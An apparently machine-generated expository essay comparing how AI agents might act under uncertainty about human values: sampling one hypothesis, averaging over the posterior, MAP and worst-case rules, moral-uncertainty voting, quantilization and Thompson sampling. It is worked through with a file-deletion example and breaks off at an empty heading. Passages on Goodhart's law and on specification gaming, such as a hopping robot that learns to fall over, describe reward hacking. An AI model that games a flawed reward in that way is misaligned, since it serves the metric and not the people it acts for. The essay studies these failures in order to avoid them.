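# Should AI agents act on one sampled hypothesis of human values or on the full posterior?

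## The choice between one sampled reading and the whole range of readings

An AI agent that acts for other people usually has to do so without a full account of what they want. One way to handle this is to give the agent several possible readings of their preferences, each with a probability that it revises as evidence comes in. The agent then needs a way to choose an action. It can draw one reading at random, with likelier readings drawn more often, and act as if that reading were true. Or it can score every available action under every reading, weight the scores by the probabilities, and take the action with the highest average. Two agents with identical beliefs can therefore act quite differently, and the difference may matter a lot where mistakes are permanent.

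A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by a person's preferences. A value hypothesis is one possible reading of what that person wants, expressed as a reward function.

### Why the agent has to infer preferences

Trying to write down the correct reward function and have the agent maximise it tends to fail, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with an example. An engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind. The robot later meets lava, to which her reward function assigns no sensible value, and it may drive straight in. The paper therefore treats a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, tied to the situations the designer had in mind. A reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same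 behaviour on grass and dirt as the one Alice wrote, so her having written the one that ignores lava is no reason to rule out the other.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this treatment to most of what a person does around a machine, such as demonstrating a task, comparing two behaviours, pushing a robot arm aside, giving an instruction or switching the machine off. In each case they model the person as choosing from a set of options, which is often unstated. Someone who hits the off switch could have left the robot running, so the robot can infer that the person prefers stopping to whatever was about to happen. Ratings of a chatbot's answers can be modelled the same way. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the unstated options are a weakness, since a robot that guesses them wrongly will infer the wrong preferences.

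Each piece of evidence rules out some readings and leaves others possible. Jeon and colleagues work through a small grid world with a rug in it. If a person prefers the route around the rug to the route across it, that rules out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good. The comparison doesn't show how much the person cares about the destination, because both routes end there. A full demonstration rules out more reward functions but still leaves a whole region of them possible. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a simpler case, in which an expert keeps returning to one state, and the next move from there leads by chance to any of three states. The expert could be trying to reach any of the three.

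More data does not always fix this. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of demonstrations can separate two reward functions that lead to exactly the same behaviour. Often this is harmless because the same action is best under all the remaining reward functions, but it becomes a problem when the setting changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data and when rewards may depend on where an action leads, evidence from one environment can leave an action's reward entirely undetermined in another environment where the action has different consequences. Problems can also arise when the setting stays the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example of two reward functions that generate identical comparisons but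 have different best actions from the same starting point.

### How Bayes' rule weighs the readings

Bayes' rule turns this partial evidence into probabilities. For a reward function R and data D,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability the agent gave to R beforehand. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the person's behaviour if R described their preferences. The result, P(R | D), is the posterior.

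The likelihood needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one allows for mistakes. In the version Jeon and colleagues use, the probability that a person picks option c is

P(c | R) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

with the sum running over all the options c′ the person had. The number β stands for how reliably people pick what they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random and their behaviour carries no information. As β grows very large, every choice becomes a hard constraint: the chosen option must be at least as good as all the others. Ramachandran and Amir use the same form for demonstrations, with the long-run value of each action in place of its immediate reward.

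For example, a user might tell an assistant to clear up a shared drive full of old project files. On reading 1, the user wants the space back and has no use for the files. On reading 2, the user wants a tidy drive but still needs the files. On reading 3, the files are legal records that the organisation has to keep, whatever the user had in mind. Suppose the assistant gives these readings priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It estimates that the probability of a user saying "clear up", rather than something more specific, is 0.6 under reading 1, 0.3 under reading 2 and 0.2 under reading 3. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.40, gives posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

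Nobody can list every possible intention behind a sentence, so agents built on language models approximate the posterior. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a handful of candidate intents and scores how well each fits the conversation. This small weighted set stands in for the posterior. The approximation makes it easy to see that the agent assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those it considers. If the language model never proposes "these are legal records", that reading gets probability zero, and no rule for using the posterior can recover it.

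*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic worry that a posterior over reward functions represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one at all. This seems right, but it counts equally against every decision rule that starts from such a posterior.

### Four decision rules

Let R₁, R₂, … be the value hypotheses and p₁, p₂, … their posterior probabilities. Rᵢ(a) is the score of action a under hypothesis i, and "argmax" means the action that makes the expression after it largest.

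A sampling agent draws one hypothesis i with probability pᵢ and acts as if it were true:

a = argmax Rᵢ(a), with i drawn at random from the posterior

The agent therefore takes each action with exactly the probability it assigns to that action being the best one. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the rule by this property. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, applies the rule repeatedly and updates the posterior after each piece of feedback.

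A full-posterior agent picks the action with the highest expected value over all the hypotheses:

a = argmax Σᵢ pᵢ · Rᵢ(a)

Ramachandran and Amir prove that in tasks with many steps, the plan that loses least on average is the optimal plan for the mean reward function, provided the posterior stays fixed while the agent acts. This holds because a plan's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states it passes through, so averaging its value over many reward functions gives the same number as calculating its value once with the mean reward function. The agent can therefore solve one planning problem instead of thousands.

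A most-likely-hypothesis agent always acts on the single most probable reading:

a = argmax Rₖ(a), where k is the hypothesis with the largest pᵢ

Statisticians call the most likely hypothesis the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, choice. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits Choi and Kim with introducing it to reward inference as a replacement for the posterior mean. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises the argument for MAP, which is that the mean includes many reward functions that fit the demonstrations badly, so the resulting plan can contradict what the demonstrator did. Ramachandran and Amir had objected to MAP because posteriors over rewards typically have several separate peaks, and the tallest may be a poor summary of the rest. The two sides differ mainly over whether to trust the posterior. If its probabilities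 are right, the theorem about the mean holds, and an agent using the MAP choice can do no better on average than one using the full posterior. If the posterior gives far too much weight to reward functions that fit badly, discarding most of it may help.

A cautious rule uses the whole posterior but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. One version subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

a = argmax [ Σᵢ pᵢ · Rᵢ(a) − λ · s(a) ]

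Here s(a) is the standard deviation of the action's score across the hypotheses, and λ sets how heavily the agent penalizes it. With λ = 0, this is the full-posterior rule. In another version, the agent finds each action's lowest score under any plausible hypothesis and picks the action for which that score is highest. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both kinds, along with a version that compares each state with a fixed baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine a posterior with risk-averse planning so that their robot avoids the lava, because its candidate reward functions disagree about it.

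The two rules also require different information about human values. If every score under reading 3 were multiplied by a hundred, the sampling agent would behave exactly as before, since it only considers which action is best under the reading it drew. The full-posterior agent might choose a completely different action. It therefore matters whether the data show how much people care about each option or only which options they prefer. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of preferences. Comparisons that contain mistakes can be more informative if people make more mistakes when two options are close and if the agent models that pattern correctly, which is hard to do.

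### The shared drive, worked through

Back to the assistant and the old project files. It can delete them for good or move them to an archive.

| Reading | Probability | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user has no use for the files | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| 2. The user still needs the files | 0.3 | −20 | 10 |
| 3. The files are legal records | 0.1 | −200 | 5 |

Deleting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −20. Archiving has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1, so the full-posterior agent archives.

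The sampling agent draws reading 1 with probability 0.6 and deletes the files; otherwise it archives them. Its expected value is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 7.1 = −9.16. The draw is independent of what the files are, so the chance that the agent deletes files that are legal records is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. The most-likely-hypothesis agent always acts on reading 1.

| Agent | Chance of deleting | Expected value | Chance of destroying legal records |
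|---|---|---|---|
| Full-posterior | 0% | 7.1 | 0% |
| Cautious (worst case) | 0% | 7.1 | 0% |
| Sampling | 60% | −9.16 | 6% |
| Most-likely-hypothesis | 100% | −20 | 10% |

The legal records make the losses much larger, but archiving scores higher than deleting even without them. With reading 3 removed and the other two readings rescaled to probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, deleting scores 0 and archiving scores 7.33.

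A third option is a recycle bin that keeps files for ninety days, which scores 9, 8 and 4 under the three readings. Its expected value is 8.2, so the full-posterior agent chooses it. The sampling agent never chooses this compromise, because it acts on one reading at a time, and under each reading some other action scores higher.

The worst-case rule and the full-posterior rule agree in the original table, but they differ when the bad reading is unlikely enough. Suppose the bin is not available, the user confirms that nobody needs the files, and a check of the retention list lowers the probability of the legal-records reading to 1%, leaving reading 1 at 99%. Deleting now has an expected value of 7.9, and archiving has 5.99. The full-posterior agent deletes, with a 1% risk of destroying legal records. The sampling agent's risk is very slightly lower, at 0.99%. The worst-case rule still archives,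 which gives up about 1.9 points of expected value. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much one trusts the 1% estimate and the value of −200 assigned to destroying legal records.

### One choice or many, and what the agent learns in between

Arguments about these rules often conflate three questions: how many choices the agent faces, whether it gets feedback, and whether it plans to learn.

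The number of choices matters because an experiment can only improve later choices. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) contrasts a highway billboard with an online advertisement. The billboard changes every few months and everyone on the road sees it, so trying out a weak design is very expensive. A website can show a different ad to each visitor and learn from every click. An assistant that clears one drive once is in the billboard advertiser's position or a worse one, since it has no later choice in which to use what it learns.

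Many choices do not guarantee any feedback. An assistant might clear a hundred such drives for a hundred different users before anyone looks for a missing file, so its posterior would never change. If it samples a new hypothesis for each drive, it will delete about sixty and destroy legal records in about six. If it keeps its first sample for the whole batch, the expected number is still six, but there is a 60% chance of losing about ten sets of records and a 40% chance of losing none. How long an agent keeps a sampled hypothesis before drawing again is called its holding time. Feedback may also be indirect. In the standard advertising problem, the agent sees the clicks it is trying to increase. By contrast, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) models an assistant that helps over many rounds and sees what the person does each time, but never the preference behind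 it.

Whether the agent plans to learn is, I suspect, where most of the confusion lies.

An agent that uses the full posterior can still explore if it plans more than one step ahead. Suppose, as Russo and colleagues do, that an agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with success rates near 60% and 40%, and a third only a handful of times, with an expected rate of about 40%. An agent that maximises the expected value of its next action will stay with the first, probably for ever, and never learn whether the third is better. Thompson sampling tries the third about 18% of the time and almost never tries the second. The expected-value agent fails to explore because it looks only one step ahead, not because it averages over the posterior. A full-posterior agent can instead score whole courses of action, including what it would learn along the way and how that would change its later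 choices. It then weighs the value of information, which is the expected improvement in later decisions from learning something, against any loss from gathering it. On the shared drive, such an agent might well ask the user first.

Murphy describes this forward-looking agent as optimal given its prior, with no need for added randomness, but its plan is hard to compute. With n options that each succeed or fail and h steps to plan for, the number of possible belief states grows roughly as h to the power 2n, which is about 10²⁰ for five options and a hundred steps. Efficient solutions exist for some special cases, but people generally approximate, and Murphy presents Thompson sampling as a common way to do so. If sampling beats a short-sighted agent that uses the full posterior, that is therefore a much weaker result than beating one that plans to learn.

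### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Decision theory covers a single choice and takes the probabilities and scores as given. Proofs about repeated choice measure regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. They can show how fast an agent learns when it gets feedback and can recover from its mistakes. Other results cover permanent harm. Proofs that assume realizability, meaning that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one, can't be used to check whether a real agent's list is any good.

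Experiments on how people choose under uncertainty can inform the likelihood model an agent needs to interpret human behaviour, but they are only weakly relevant to how the agent itself should choose. Trials with assistive robots and simulated helpers test whether a decision rule still works when approximated, often in small worlds where the experimenter wrote the true reward function and can check the answer. Work on reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people would approve of an output, can show whether disagreement among several networks is a usable sign of error. Tests of language-model agents are closest to the shared-drive case because they record what current systems do with an ambiguous request, but behaviour alone rarely reveals which rule, if any, produced it.

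## What decision theory says about a single choice

Suppose the assistant with the shared drive has one decision to make, holds a correct posterior, and will never find out how things went. No random choice can then do better on average than the single best action. Write V(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ · Rᵢ(a) for the expected value of action a over all the value hypotheses. An agent that takes each action with probability q(a) has an expected value of

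Σₐ q(a) · V(a) ≤ maxₐ V(a)

since a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The two sides are equal only if every action the agent might take ties for best. A sampling agent runs one particular lottery of this kind, where q(a) is the probability that a is the best action. It can tie with the full-posterior agent, but it can't win.

This assumes that the draw carries no information about which hypothesis is true, which is safe enough for a random number generator. It also assumes that nothing the agent learns can improve a later decision, that the probabilities are right, that scores under different hypotheses are in the same units, and that nobody adjusts the situation in response to the agent's rule. These other assumptions are all open to doubt when the hypotheses are about human values.

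### Why the mean reward function is enough

The same result covers whole plans, which is the theorem of Ramachandran and Amir about the mean reward function. Their proof starts from the standard equation for a plan's value. Fix a plan, and let T be the matrix of probabilities that it leads from each state to each other state. The value of starting somewhere is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the plan leads next:

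V = R + γTV, and therefore V = (I − γT)⁻¹ R

Here R lists the reward in each state, γ is a discount factor below 1, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ depends on the plan and the environment but not on the rewards. Each row counts how often the plan can expect to visit each state from a given start, with later visits counting for less. Call the row for the agent's starting state w. The plan's value is w · R, and its average over the posterior is

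E[w · R] = w · E[R]

The right-hand side is the plan's value under the mean reward function, so the same plan comes out best either way.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem in terms of policy loss, which is how much value a plan gives up compared with the best plan for the true reward function. The best plan's value doesn't depend on which plan the agent picks, so minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected value. They claim this for a family of ways to combine losses from different starting states. Their proof works for an agent with a single starting state, or for a plain sum over several, but not for the square root of the summed squares. For example, a plan that loses (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability has a lower average loss from each starting state than a plan that always loses (1.1, 1.1). But its expected square root of summed squares is higher, at 2 compared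 with about 1.56.

A sampling agent draws one reward function at random and acts on it. The paper's algorithm also draws at random, but it draws many reward functions to estimate the mean, then plans once for that mean.

### When the posterior is wrong

A real agent's posterior over human values will be an approximation. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that this undermines the case for averaging. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises hard for it. If every candidate reward function is somewhat wrong, their weighted average is also a somewhat wrong reward function. It may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation, but it's hard to see why it would never break down.

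Averaging gives an agent some reason to avoid actions that are terrible under one hypothesis. Demski considers this incentive weak, because moderate gains under many other hypotheses can outweigh the terrible result. On a first pass, the true hypothesis is guaranteed influence only if its weight is above one half. Below that, some outcome might be so good under all the others that the agent accepts the worst possible result under the true one. A hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the outcome.

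Stuart Armstrong, whose earlier defence of Bayesian averaging prompted the essay, replied in the discussion below *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that this holds only if value is roughly linear in resources. Say an assistant has 100 gigabytes of storage to split between the files of two projects. The user needs project A's files with probability 0.9 and project B's with probability 0.1. If every gigabyte of the needed files is worth the same, the full-posterior agent gives all 100 to A. If value instead rises with the logarithm of the space, so that the first few gigabytes matter far more than the last few, the agent maximises 0.9 · log(a) + 0.1 · log(100 − a). The best split is then 90 for A and 10 for B, in proportion to their probabilities. A sampling agent would still give everything to one project, because that is best under either hypothesis alone.

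Demski agreed that further assumptions can help, but was wary of assumptions about resources. Plausible hypotheses are all attempts to explain the same human behaviour, so they should overlap a good deal, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while badly failing one. Demski didn't think this overlap was quite enough either.

Armstrong's later essay, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, relies more on whoever writes the hypotheses. Some things, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for anything else to have value, and the agent can include hypotheses on which losing them destroys all value. If a tenth of the candidates on its list are necessary and it can't tell which, losing any one of them lowers the expected value by about a tenth. Getting that fraction slightly wrong does limited damage, but leaving a necessity off the list, or treating it as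 one more good to trade away, can be disastrous.

*AISC team report*, a 2023 write-up from the research programme AI Safety Camp, explains that even if an agent's estimate of each action's value is unbiased, its estimate for the action it picks will be too high on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours actions with positive errors. An agent with correct beliefs about those errors can correct for this. In some of the team's simulated cases, where the size of the errors varies between actions, the corrected value rises with the estimate at first, then falls for very high estimates, which are mostly error. But an agent whose beliefs are only approximate is still maximising an approximation, so Goodhart's law applies to its corrected values too.

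The sampling agent draws from the same flawed posterior, so it isn't obvious that any of this helps it. But if the posterior includes the true hypothesis and gives it too little weight, the sampling agent will at least act on that hypothesis occasionally. A simpler version of the shared drive case gives a rough idea of how much that helps.

| Reading | Probability | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
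| 1. The user has no use for the files | 0.9 | 10 | 6 |
| 3. The files are legal records | 0.1 | −20 | 5 |

Deleting has an expected value of 7 and archiving 5.9, so the full-posterior agent always deletes, which destroys legal records in 10% of cases. The sampling agent deletes nine times in ten, so it destroys legal records in 9% of cases. Its expected value is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5.9 = 6.89. Sampling therefore reduces the chance of destroying legal records by one percentage point and reduces expected value by 0.11.

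Now suppose the posterior is miscalibrated and 30% of such drives hold legal records. Deleting is then worth 1 on average and archiving 5.7. The full-posterior agent still believes the rate is 10%, so it deletes and gets 1. The sampling agent gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5.7 = 1.47. So when an agent's beliefs are wrong, choosing randomly can beat taking the action that looks best. But the sampling agent recovers only a tenth of the value lost to the error, because it archives only a tenth of the time, and it does better only if the true rate is above about 14%.

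Anyone who finds it unacceptable to destroy records in 10% of cases can do better by lowering the score for deleting legal records than by sampling a hypothesis. The full-posterior agent switches to archiving once that score falls below −31, so objecting to its behaviour more or less amounts to saying that the original score of −20 was wrong. Armstrong argues more generally that a good reason for departing from the average is usually information that the average should have included. This argument is persuasive when someone can supply the right number, but less so when nobody can, and worst-case rules are appealing in those cases.

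### Scores in the same units

Doubling both scores under reading 3, to −40 and 10, lowers the expected value of deleting to 5 and raises that of archiving to 6.4. The full-posterior agent now archives, while the sampling agent, which ignores scale, still deletes 90% of the time. Whether this favors averaging depends on why the scores doubled. If destroying the records really is twice as bad as the designer thought, the sampling agent is ignoring something important. If the new numbers are an accident of how someone wrote the reward function, the full-posterior agent has changed its action for no good reason.

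For hypotheses about one person, data on their choices partly fix the scale. But in the usual model of error-prone choice, the probabilities depend only on the product β · R, where R is the reward and β measures how carefully the person chooses. Someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as someone who cares little but chooses carefully, so the scores are comparable only after the designer picks a value for β.

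The problem is harder when the hypotheses are whole moral outlooks, which philosophers study under the name of moral uncertainty. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends averaging across moral theories. It argues that one should maximise expected choice-worthiness, where choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option, provided that the theories give numerical scores in comparable units.

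In one of MacAskill and Ord's cases, a doctor, Susan, has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving it all to Anne produces welfare of 50 for Anne and 0 for Charlotte. Giving it all to Charlotte produces 0 for Anne and 100 for Charlotte, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. Splitting is a close second on both views, and its expected score is 73.5, against 50 for either alternative. MacAskill and Ord conclude that a rule must be wrong if it always picks an option that is best according to some theory the person thinks possible. They are arguing against rules that follow the most likely theory or pick the option most likely to be right. Their conclusion applies equally to an agent that acts on one sampled hypothesis, because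 it would give the whole vial to one patient.

Philosophers call their version of the agent that acts on the most likely hypothesis "My Favorite Theory", and object that its advice depends on how one counts theories. Under this rule, someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival should follow utilitarianism. If they then learn that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and give each 30%, they should switch to the rival, even though both forms recommend what utilitarianism recommended before. A sampling agent doesn't have this problem, because the two forms together still make up 60% of its draws.

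"My Favorite Option" also avoids the counting problem, by choosing whichever action is most likely to be right. But a series of such choices can leave someone with a worse option than they started with. MacAskill and Ord describe someone with three almost equally credible theories who swaps A for B, B for C, and then C for A′. Two of the three theories favour each swap, yet A′ is worse than A on every theory. With their numbers, an agent that sampled a new theory at each offer would make all three swaps about 30% of the time. An agent that maximises expected choice-worthiness would never make all three, because it gives each option one fixed score.

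MacAskill and Ord argue that doubt about values should be treated the same way as doubt about facts. Someone might be certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She might not know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to work that out before deciding what to eat. MacAskill and Ord would accept a risk-averse rule for doubt about values if it is also the right rule for doubt about facts.

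### Voting when the units don't match

Where no common scale exists, most proposals use some kind of vote. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, deals separately with averaging, voting, and statistical ways of putting different theories' scores on one scale. Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, proposed in 2009, gives each theory delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. The option with the most votes wins, but Bostrom suggested that delegates should act as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes. This gives theories with few delegates some bargaining power without the risk of actually choosing at random.

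Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built voting rules into learning agents. They tested agents on small grid-world versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. The agents weighed a utilitarian theory, which counted everyone harmed, against a deontological theory, which counted only harm the agent itself caused. Changing the deontological penalty from −1 to −10 for diverting the trolley greatly changed when an agent that averaged the theories' scores intervened, though both penalties represent the same preferences.

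One proposed alternative, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes, weights the votes by the theory's probability, and trains a voting policy for each theory to spend its budget strategically. In a single trolley problem, the more probable theory always won, no matter how many people were on the track. The agent almost never took a middle option between pushing a man in front of the trolley and doing nothing. Another rule, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread and then averages them. An agent using this rule responded to the number of people at risk and chose the compromise. But adding a "doomsday" option that would never be chosen under either theory often changed its choice between the other two options.

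Rescaling can also discard too much information about the stakes. With only two options and one situation, every theory's scores become +1 and −1, so variance voting picks the option favored by theories with more total probability. In the original shared-drive example, it would delete the files despite a 10% chance that deleting would score −200. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents avoided this problem because they measured the spread of scores over many situations with different numbers of people at risk.

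Ecoffet and Lehman also discuss drawing a theory at random and acting on it, as the sampling agent does. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. Ecoffet and Lehman object that it allows no compromise between theories, and they worry about fringe views. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet permanently, an agent that draws again at every step, and always has that option, has about a 63% chance of doing it within a thousand steps. They doubt that drawing only once, before deployment, would solve the problem, because many teams would deploy agents, each with its own draw, and every change to the probabilities would require a new draw.

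*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories instead, so that any difference under a higher-ranked theory outweighs every difference under a lower-ranked one. This requires neither common units nor a lottery. But it seems drastic when one theory is only slightly less credible than its rival, and choosing between theories of equal rank still requires another rule.

### Giving every hypothesis a share

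Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, gives random choice a rationale of its own. He groups Thompson sampling with Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, as methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, or equivalently the expected logarithm of some quantity. For a single choice among hypotheses, the agent picks its probabilities q to maximise

Σᵢ pᵢ · log q(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the best action under hypothesis i. The solution is exactly the sampling rule. In the original shared-drive example, deleting is best with probability 0.6 and archiving with probability 0.4. An agent that deletes 60% of the time achieves a geometric average of 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4, or about 0.51. Tossing a fair coin achieves 0.5. Always archiving achieves 0, because the reading on which deletion is best gets no chance at all. The formula contains only the chance of each hypothesis's best action, which is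 why sampling ignores both units and compromises.

Garrabrant accepts that this conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. Under those axioms, if archiving is at least as good as deleting, no lottery between them can be better than archiving. He rejects the axioms. Three years later, *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tried to rebuild the theory from small pieces and found many open questions.

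The value of this kind of fairness depends on what the hypotheses describe. If they describe several people who share the drive, a lottery gives each person some chance of getting their way, which may well be fairer than always siding with the majority. If they describe one user, at most one of them is true, and it's hard to see why fairness would require giving the false ones a chance of being acted on.

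The sampling agent's choice also depends on how the designer lists the hypotheses. Readings 1 and 3 could both describe a user who just wants the space back, and differ only on the factual question of whether the organisation has to keep the files. Merging them gives one hypothesis with probability 0.7, on which deleting scores (0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 200) / 0.7 = −20 and archiving about 5.9. Archiving is now best on every hypothesis, so the sampling agent always archives, though it deleted 60% of the time before the merger. The full-posterior agent archives either way. If people often can't say whether a doubt concerns facts or values, as in the example of the chicken, this dependence looks like a serious defect in a rule for single choices.

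### Opponents and quantilization

The case for randomness is much stronger when someone can predict the agent and take advantage of it. In the comments on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, one reader gives the example of a vehicle crossing ground where an enemy has laid mines. Suppose there are two roads and the enemy can mine one. A clear trip scores 10 by the short road and 6 by the long road. Hitting a mine scores −20 on the short road and 0 on the long road, where it only ends the trip. If the agent always takes the same road, the enemy will mine it. If it takes the short road with probability 1/6, it can expect about 1.7 wherever the mine is, and no other strategy guarantees as much. The earlier proof against random choice doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the probabilities stay the same whatever rule the agent uses.

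However, drawing from the posterior gives a different lottery. The enemy's best strategy in this game is to mine the short road about 28% of the time. A sampling agent that knows this will draw "the mine is on the long road" 72% of the time and take the short one. An enemy who notices will mine the short road every time, and the agent's expected score will drop to about −12.8. An agent that maximises expected value will do better by choosing the 1/6 lottery, provided it counts lotteries among its options and allows for the enemy's response.

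A powerful search for high scores tends to find whatever errors the reward function contains. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization as a way to limit this. The agent starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person in its position might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer that uses the top tenth causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, even for harms that the utility function leaves out. The bound holds because restricting the choice to the top tenth can't make any action more than ten times as likely. If one in a thousand ordinary ways of clearing a drive destroys something irreplaceable, the quantilizer does so at most 1% of the time. A maximiser might do it every time if that method scored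 highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely to be safe.

Demski regards quantilization as evidence that representing uncertainty doesn't by itself make unlimited optimisation safe. That seems right, but it gives little support to acting on one sampled hypothesis. A quantilizer draws from actions that people might plausibly take, whereas a sampling agent draws a hypothesis and then looks for the best action under it, however strange, so no comparable bound applies. Quantilization is also compatible with using the full posterior, because the agent can rank the actions by their expected value over all the hypotheses.

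The guarantee also has conditions. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines the part of the true reward that the written reward function omits. If that part has an upper limit, quantilization gives the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, either maximising the written reward or imitating the demonstrations does better. If it has neither, only imitation has any guarantee.

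Carey also trained agents on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, with a misleading reward in each. The maximiser for a hopping robot, for instance, learned to lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true score in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at video pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

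## Learning from repeated feedback and staying consistent

The case for acting on a sampled hypothesis is much stronger when an agent makes many choices and sees how each one turns out. An action that looks worse now can then lead to better results overall by improving later decisions. Researchers usually study this with a problem called the multi-armed bandit. In the two-armed version, each of two options succeeds at a fixed rate that the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the result of the option it picks.

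### Thompson sampling, round by round

Suppose an assistant sends someone a short or long news briefing every morning, and the reader marks it useful or not useful. A value hypothesis is a pair of rates, one for how often this reader finds short briefings useful and one for how often they find long briefings useful. At the start, the assistant treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for both formats.

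A beta distribution is a convenient way to store these beliefs. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b). Both formats start at Beta(1, 1). A useful briefing adds one to that format's a, and a useless one adds one to its b. Each round of Thompson sampling has four steps. The assistant draws a rate for each format from its current distribution, sends the format with the higher draw, observes the reaction, and updates the distribution for the format it sent. Three mornings might go like this:

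| Round | Draw for short | Draw for long | Sent | Reaction | Short afterwards | Long afterwards | Chance of sending long next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | Short | Useful | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 33% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.71 | Long | Not useful | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 17% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | Short | Not useful | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1, 2) | 30% |

The last column also gives the posterior probability that long briefings are better. This probability falls when a long briefing fails and rises when a short one fails. As reactions accumulate, both distributions narrow and the assistant sends the worse format less and less often.

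Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading, in which the agent draws an imagined reaction for each option instead of a rate. That agent would never settle on the better option. Even if it knew the rates were 90% and 70%, it would pick the worse option about 40% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss.

### How a short-sighted agent gets stuck

A full-posterior agent that looks only one step ahead sends whichever format has the higher mean estimated usefulness. Suppose the reader finds 70% of short briefings useful and 90% of long ones, and the assistant starts with a short one. If the reader likes it, the mean for short rises to 2/3 while the mean for long stays at 1/2. The assistant will keep sending short briefings for as long as successes outnumber failures. The chance that successes outnumber failures from the first briefing onward is 0.7 − 0.3, or 40%, and in those cases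 the reader never sees a long briefing.

Russo and colleagues ran ten thousand simulations of a similar problem, with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The short-sighted agent sometimes settled on one of the worse options and kept choosing it. After a thousand rounds, Thompson sampling was choosing the best option in the vast majority of runs.

A cruder remedy is to act at random on a small fixed share of rounds. This wastes trials on options the agent already has good reason to think are bad, and the waste grows with the number of options. In another of their simulations, an agent had to find the fastest of 184,756 routes to work, and it learned far more slowly this way than with Thompson sampling.

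### What planning ahead gains and costs

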